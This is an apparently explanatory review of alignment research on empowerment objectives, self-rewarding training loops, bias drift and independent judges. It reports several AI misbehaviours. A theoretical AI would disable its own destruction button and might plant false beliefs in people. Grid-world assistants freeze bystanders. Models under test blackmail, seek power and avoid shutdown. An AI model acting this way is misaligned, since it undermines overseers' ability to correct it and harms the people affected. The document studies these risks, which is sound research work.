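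The study provides no evidence about data scale, because all the trained assistants learned from the same 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution by Gemma that nobody had checked for correctness. More programs would probably help an assistant recognise routine code in more settings, but they would not teach it to distinguish a program that sorts invoices from one that steals passwords, because both contain routine code and the objective treats them alike.

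### Bystanders

Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't meet. The assistant's objective doesn't include the team, so it obstructs them without aiming to.

The researchers studied this problem in small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to target squares, and a new target appears whenever one of them arrives. Boxes and walls can block their way. The researchers trained the assistant by reinforcement learning either to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment over time was lower than it would have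 been with an assistant that acted at random.

They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
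| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant had the most power. The assistant that inferred goals, when it could freeze the bystander, did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because it already assumed in its calculations that the bystander moved at random. Its better result may therefore be due more to this modelling choice than to concern for the bystander.

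In one layout, the assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing. The bystander started in a corner behind a box, which the assistant could have moved but left there because the user never had a reason to go to that corner. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target.

These percentages need careful interpretation because the paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small. If an assistant had no systematic effect on the bystander, small gains and losses might be about equally common, so a rate near 50% is weak evidence of a tendency to harm. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence. The grids are also tiny, and the simulated bystander never learned to avoid the assistant.

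More training data would not make these assistants more considerate, since their reward doesn't include the bystander's options. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment and tested it on 110 layouts. The original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer targets. The layouts seem to have been unusually difficult cases, since harm was far more common in them than in the main experiment.

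### Sharing power among many people

A simple sum of people's empowerment gives every bit equal weight, so a large gain for one person can outweigh another's loss of all their options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an objective that limits such trade-offs.

They began by replacing channel capacity with a measure of the goals a person can actually reach. A goal here is any condition that she might want the world to satisfy. For each goal $g$, the AI estimates the probability $V(g)$ that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for how she expects others to behave. Her power is

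$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2$$

If she can achieve any one of $k$ goals with certainty, this equals $\log_2 k$, the same as channel capacity in the simple grid. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. Two goals that she can achieve with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

This measure handles the cipher machine much better. Suppose her keystrokes could lead to a million different futures but she has no idea which keys lead where. Her chance of bringing about any particular future is then one in a million, and $W$ is about −20 bits, whereas channel capacity could be as high as +20 bits.

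In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a similar measure from explicit axioms, together with a formula for combining the power of different people:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the objective opposes inequality. One of the axioms requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 2 bits each give $P = 1$. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, $P$ falls to 0.68, although a simple sum would be 4 in both cases. Two further formulas extend this to future times and uncertain outcomes, and penalise sharp changes in power and risky plans.

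The formula also offers some protection for a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to zero. With three people at 1 bit each, however, raising two of them above 2 bits each would justify taking away the third person's only choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to at most $2^{\xi} - 1$ others who start with 1 bit. To protect one person against gains to 8 billion such people, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. Data about how the world works can't determine the right value of $\xi$, because choosing it is a moral decision.

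In theory, an AI with this objective would avoid some of the faults of one that maximises channel capacity. A capacity-maximising AI would offer a person as many options as possible, even if she couldn't compare them. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their AI would offer about $e^{\beta} - 1$ options if power is measured with squared probabilities, where $\beta$ again describes how reliably the person chooses. For $\beta = 2$, that is about six. Data on people's choices can help directly here by improving the estimate of $\beta$.

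The AI would also check commands that might be mistakes. In one example, a person gives the wrong command or answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay slightly reduces the value of reaching her goal. If the AI obeys immediately, the discounted probability that she gets what she wants is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly.

The experimental evidence is still very limited. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Because there was only one person, the experiment didn't test whether the robot would share power fairly among people. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests in large environments with real people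 to later work.

Heitzig and Potham also identify some troubling incentives. Their AI would usually let people pause it, but it would tend to disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs made them cooperate less well. It could also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total human power rises. But they calculate that total with the formula whose adequacy is in question. Because they accept that any such measure may miss something important, they have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

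Such a system would still need good data, because all its calculations depend on a model of the world and of human behaviour. If that model overestimated how well people can handle dangerous tools, the AI might give them out too freely. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, a form of wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

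They also suggest a compromise between empowerment and inferring goals, in which the AI gives more weight to the goals people seem likely to have and updates these weights as it learns. Data would then affect the objective as well as the predictions. This could keep the AI from wasting effort on access to flooded cellars. But if the data came mostly from one group, the AI would give the most weight to that group's goals and could overlook a loss of options that mattered mainly to other people.

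## Systems that refine their own values

Heitzig and Potham's AI would calculate people's power from a formula. A developer could instead describe a value in ordinary language and let a model train itself to express it. The model writes several answers to a request, rates how well each one expresses the value, and trains itself to make the highly rated answers more likely. The updated model then repeats the process. This loop can produce as much training data as the developer's computing power allows, without anyone having to label answers. But all the new data comes from the same model it is supposed to improve.

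### From constitutions to self-judging

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced part of the human labelling with written principles. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A preference model then supplies scores for reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a hybrid, because people still label the comparisons about helpfulness while a language model produces the harmlessness data.

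Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, rely less on outside judgement. The model first learns to follow instructions and evaluate answers from a small dataset. It then writes new instructions, answers each several times, scores the answers and trains on the resulting preferences. Yuan and colleagues aimed to make models more helpful. Anantaprayoon and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Integral AI, wanted to know whether a similar loop could teach a more abstract value.

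### Collective Agency

They call this value Collective Agency and define it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". It comes from *The Rise of Superintelligence*, a 2024 book by one of them, Jad Tarifi, who called it "freedom". Open Library's entry for the book describes freedom as "an ideal state of infinite agency", which is more than an absence of constraints. Tarifi also proposes an economy in which prices reflect how much an action contributes to freedom and well-being.

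Collective Agency has four aspects, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues consider inseparable. Knowledge is the expansion of perception and understanding, benevolence is a commitment to empower others, power is the capacity to carry out intentions, and vitality is the ability to renew, grow and endure. They argue that fixed goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness may not be enough for very capable systems, and that a value requiring balanced progress on all four discourages superficial or deceptive answers.

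The idea resembles empowerment, but instead of computing it with a formula, a language model rates how well an answer fits the definition. The value covers the AI's own agency as well as people's, and many safety tests treat an AI's pursuit of power as a danger. Benevolence is the only one of the four aspects that explicitly protects others.

### How Dynamic Alignment works

The training method, Dynamic Alignment, starts by generating prompts automatically. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed everyday goals, such as planning a family holiday, and turned each into a short scenario. Another model call checked the scenarios against a list of criteria and sent unsuitable ones back for revision. This produced 1,000 prompts, of which the researchers set aside 100 for testing.

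They then trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers under an instruction to maximise Collective Agency, and gave each a score $r_i$ from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means that the answer constrains agency, for example through misinformation or coercion, and 5 means that it greatly advances all four aspects without drawbacks. Each answer's advantage is

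$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The researchers removed the instruction about Collective Agency during this update, so that the model would learn to answer in the same way without it.

The method tolerates uniformly lenient scoring much better than biased scoring. Suppose the model gives four answers a 3 and the other four a 4, so their advantages are −1 and +1. If it added a point to every score, the advantages would stay the same. But if it added a point only to answers that mention community or growth, training would favour those answers whether or not they helped anyone.

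The model being trained also does the scoring, so the scorer changes with every update, but the definition and scoring scale stay fixed. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to follow a fixed description more closely, and provides no evidence that the model improved the value itself. Anantaprayoon and colleagues hope that later systems will learn continually from real interactions, but this prototype used a static set of prompts.

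### What the 87% result measures

The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on the 100 held-out prompts. GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers 87.2% of the time and the original's 12.8%. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.4% on a test of following instructions and from 37.0% to 36.6% on difficult science questions, and stayed at 34.4% on competition mathematics.

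This is good evidence that the training changed the model's answers in the intended direction. It is much weaker evidence of better ethics, because GPT-4.1 judged which answer better reflected Collective Agency, the concept the training had rewarded. A judge assessing honesty or fairness might have chosen differently. OpenAI also made all three models involved (the prompt writer, the model being trained and the final judge), so they may share some errors.

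The prompts were mostly ordinary tasks. In one, a volunteer has to digitise a community archive with unfamiliar software. The trained model's plan included asking the community which file formats it needed and recording a tutorial for later volunteers. GPT-4.1 praised this plan for empowering others, although the original model's plan also offered future volunteers a tutorial or handbook. The task included no incentive to deceive or harm anyone.

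The researchers showed GPT-4.1 each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdict changed. This is a sensible precaution against a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, but the win rate then describes only the remaining pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many were dropped. If 40 of the 100 pairs had been dropped, 87.2% would mean about 52 wins, 8 losses and 40 cases with no clear winner. A comparison with the original model given the Collective Agency instruction would have shown how much of the gain a prompt could achieve without training.

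The paper doesn't compare different amounts of training data, so it can't show whether 10,000 prompts would work better than 1,000. It doesn't test for harmful conduct either. Anantaprayoon and colleagues list ablations, other training scales and effects on honesty and harmlessness as future work. They also acknowledge a risk of "self-reinforced value drift" in a model that rewards itself, and plan to address concerns about circular evaluation.

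### When the value conflicts with itself

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026), by several of the same researchers, repeated Dynamic Alignment on another model, Qwen3-14B, with GPT-5.2 as the final judge. The self-trained model won 68.9% of comparisons on open-ended questions. This is a smaller margin than before, but the model and the judge had both changed.

The researchers also tested the self-trained model on 100 disputes between agents with opposed aims. In one dispute, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. When GPT-5.2 judged which model's settlements better expressed Collective Agency, the self-trained model beat the original 62.6% of the time. But it won only 39.8% of the time when GPT-5.2 judged how well the settlements resolved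 the conflict, a task that the value should help with. The researchers describe its proposals as consistent with Collective Agency but often impractical.

To remedy this, the researchers trained the model on negotiation. Two copies of the model received opposing aims and talked for up to seven turns. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had reached an agreement and scored the settlement, and failed negotiations received no reward. On conflict resolution, the resulting model won 57.1% of comparisons with the original model and 67.7% with the self-trained model. On open-ended questions about Collective Agency, it won 51.8% of comparisons with the original when both models always chose their most probable next token, and 63.4% when they sampled at random.

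An outside judge also makes errors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 gave the same score to only 28 of 100 settlements, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24. GPT-5.2 matched its own earlier scores 91% of the time, so random inconsistency was not the main cause of the disagreement. Anantaprayoon and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's, from 2.00 for the settlements GPT-4o-mini rated lowest to 3.58 for those it rated highest. Better settlements therefore tended to get higher rewards, but one judge's scores explained only about 6% of the variation in the other's ($0.24^2$).

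### How errors carry over between rounds

A simple model helps to show when such a loop improves a system. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its constants for a real one. Let $e_t$ be the error in a model's conduct after round $t$, by whatever ethical standard the developer has chosen, and suppose

$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + c$$

Here $k$ is the share of the current error that carries over to the next round, and $c$ is the new error each round adds, for instance because the written value leaves something out. If the error settles at a level $e$, then $e = ke + c$, so $e = c/(1-k)$.

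With $k = 0.5$ and $c = 0.05$, the error settles at 0.10. A model that starts at 0.30 improves to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125 over three rounds, while one that starts at 0.02 worsens to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09. If $k$ is above 1, the model's mistakes as a judge make its next version a worse judge, and the error grows. With $k = 1.2$, an initial error of 0.10 exceeds 0.60 after five rounds.

More prompts of the same kind reduce only the sampling error around these values. They don't change $k$ or $c$, so the error still settles near 0.10 in the first example and grows in the last.

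There is some theoretical support for optimism about self-rewarding. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per round. The influence of a poor starting model also fades exponentially as the rounds accumulate. But the reward in their analysis is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives an answer. Solving their training objective exactly gives

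$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\beta \log \pi_t(y)} = \pi_t(y)^{1+\beta}$$

where $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in round $t$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the update.

Suppose a model faces a dilemma with two answers and initially gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds, so the favoured answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. The theorem explains how a model can become more consistent without outside feedback, but it does not show that the model becomes more ethical. The added consistency is valuable if the model's first inclination is usually good.

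Models that judge their own outputs can also come to overrate them. *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 study of self-refinement, had models revise their answers over ten rounds. The models' scores for their own answers rose much more than the actual quality did, and the bias towards their own outputs grew in GPT-4 and Gemini as well as in weaker models. The revisions changed only the text, not the models' parameters, but a self-rewarding loop would train on inflated scores of this kind.

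### Bias over repeated rounds

Some experiments repeat the training without any judge, which isolates the effect of learning from model outputs. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest. The researchers trained it on these texts and repeated the process for five rounds.

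To measure bias, the researchers gave the model biographies it had not seen and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for each one. Their gap score combines the squared differences between the model's accuracy for men and for women in each profession. The table also gives perplexity (lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

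| Training round | Gender gap | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.18 | 16.07 | 42.1% |
| Round 1 | 15.84 | 13.60 | 42.0% |
| Round 3 | 15.90 | 12.07 | 35.5% |
| Round 5 | 19.38 | 10.55 | 32.1% |

After one round, the gap had grown by a fifth, while general knowledge had hardly changed. Perplexity fell steadily, which a developer could have mistaken for improvement. The researchers measured it on each round's own training text, so the fall mainly reflects that the synthetic biographies were easier to predict. When they kept training a model on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed at about 11 to 13.

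As the gap grew, the model mostly exaggerated existing associations, such as those between women and nursing and between men and professorships. But when the model wrote biographies from three human examples instead of an opening passage, the gap rose to 18.82 after two rounds and then fell to 13.45 by the fifth, by which time the model had become worse at identifying professions overall. The study used a very small model and measured a single kind of bias, and Proskurina and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

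Selecting outputs that people like introduces another kind of drift. Suppose users repost 55% of one kind of answer and 45% of another, and each new model trains only on the reposted answers. Each round then multiplies the odds of the first kind by 55/45. If the two kinds start out equally common, the first makes up 88% of answers after ten rounds and 98% after twenty, although users only slightly preferred it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) derives this kind of takeover for models trained only on outputs that users have selected. It also considers users whose preferences drift towards what the model already produces. New labels from those users would be a weaker check on the model, because its earlier outputs have influenced their preferences.

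### Fresh data and independent judges

Data that the AI does not influence can weaken the feedback. In the simple error model, if such independent data make up a fraction $m$ of each round's training, the multiplier on carried-over error falls from $k$ to $(1-m)k$. With $k = 1.2$ and half the data independent, the multiplier is 0.6. If $c$ stays at 0.05, the error then settles at 0.125 instead of growing. The independent data must also be good, because their errors add to $c$.

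*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar condition through a more rigorous analysis of two models that train on real data, their own outputs and each other's. If a quantity $\kappa$ is below 1, the models' distance from a stable state after $t$ rounds is at most $\kappa^t$ times the initial distance. A larger share of real data lowers $\kappa$. The condition guarantees that the models approach a stable state, but people may not like the outputs the models produce there.

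Earlier work found that when a model trains in isolation, using outputs selected by people improves its agreement with their preferences. When two models train on each other's outputs, more selection can reduce that agreement. For example, if a captioning model's users prefer very short captions and an image generator trains on those captions, the generator may start producing vaguer pictures, which then make the captioning model worse when it trains on them. This situation is more realistic than one model training only on its own outputs, because many developers collect one another's outputs from the web.

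Researchers disagree about how much fresh data can achieve. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity in a model's outputs but did not stop it. Proskurina and colleagues cite later studies in which enough human data prevented a general collapse. In Proskurina and colleagues' own experiments, the gender gap peaked at 18.34 when each round began from an earlier model, compared with 20.37 under continuous training, where each round began from the latest model.

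Comparing judges can catch some errors before they enter the training data. *CREAM* (2024) has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers, and gives less weight to preferences on which they disagree. This should reduce random mistakes, but two versions of one model may well share a bias. *SAHOO* (2026) monitors how far a model has drifted from its original version. Checking only against the previous round could miss a slow change, since a limit of 2 percentage points per round would still permit a shift of 40 points over 20 rounds.

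### Self-training that passes outside tests

The most favourable evidence for self-training comes from a project at Apple and Johns Hopkins University. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification covering safety, ethics and helpfulness, plus a short list of subjects and possible failures. The model invented 935 scenarios and developed them into pairs of tasks that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. It wrote marking criteria for each task and checked its own work. It then wrote 16 answers to each task with the specification in view, and trained on the best answer that satisfied every section of the specification.

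The training used single exchanges, but some of the tests had the model act as an agent over many steps. The rate of blackmail and other harmful acts in the agentic misalignment tests fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The model also did less of the harmful work in AgentHarm without getting worse at the benchmark's harmless tasks. These results are more convincing than the 87.2% for Collective Agency because other researchers designed the tests, and the tests measure what a model does rather than how well it expresses the training value.

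Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of data. They kept the scenarios fixed and trained on one, two, four or eight task pairs developed from each. The last column of the table shows how often the model pursued goals such as avoiding shutdown.

| Task pairs per scenario | Agentic misalignment | AgentHarm score (lower is safer) | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.1% | 22.6 | 56.6% |
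| 1 | 9.8% | 16.0 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 16.3 | 17.1% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 15.9 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 14.8 | 19.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the smallest dataset, and increasing the data from two pairs to eight brought no consistent improvement. The method of judging mattered more. In a reinforcement learning version, scoring answers only against the general specification raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than before training. Adding criteria for each task reduced it to 14.9. When the researchers removed the step in which the model checked and revised its tasks, the agentic misalignment rate rose from 9.0% to 20.3%. A model's judgement of its own work can therefore be useful, at least when it has detailed criteria to apply.

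The improvement also depended on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning switched off, the best version's misalignment rate was 38.4%. The researchers ran only one round of self-training, so the experiment can't show whether errors would shrink or grow over many rounds.

People still supplied the values. The specification drew on Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on the specification in *Model Spec Midtraining*, which had already reduced misconduct on the same agentic tests. The results depended heavily on what the specification contained. A version about safety alone reduced misalignment the most, but the model's score on harmless agent tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-training could reinforce a specification with flawed or narrow values.

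In an earlier experiment, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had models label data so that the labels were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the datasets' own labels for recognising common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging helpfulness. But the method did no better than chance at discovering an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for poems about the sun. Self-training can make better use of moral knowledge that a model already has, but it can't reveal what a particular community wants if nothing in the model makes that stand out.

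AI systems can also design the training for other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents proposed data and methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Unlike a purely self-rewarding system, the agents could use existing public benchmarks for these problems to see when a method had failed.
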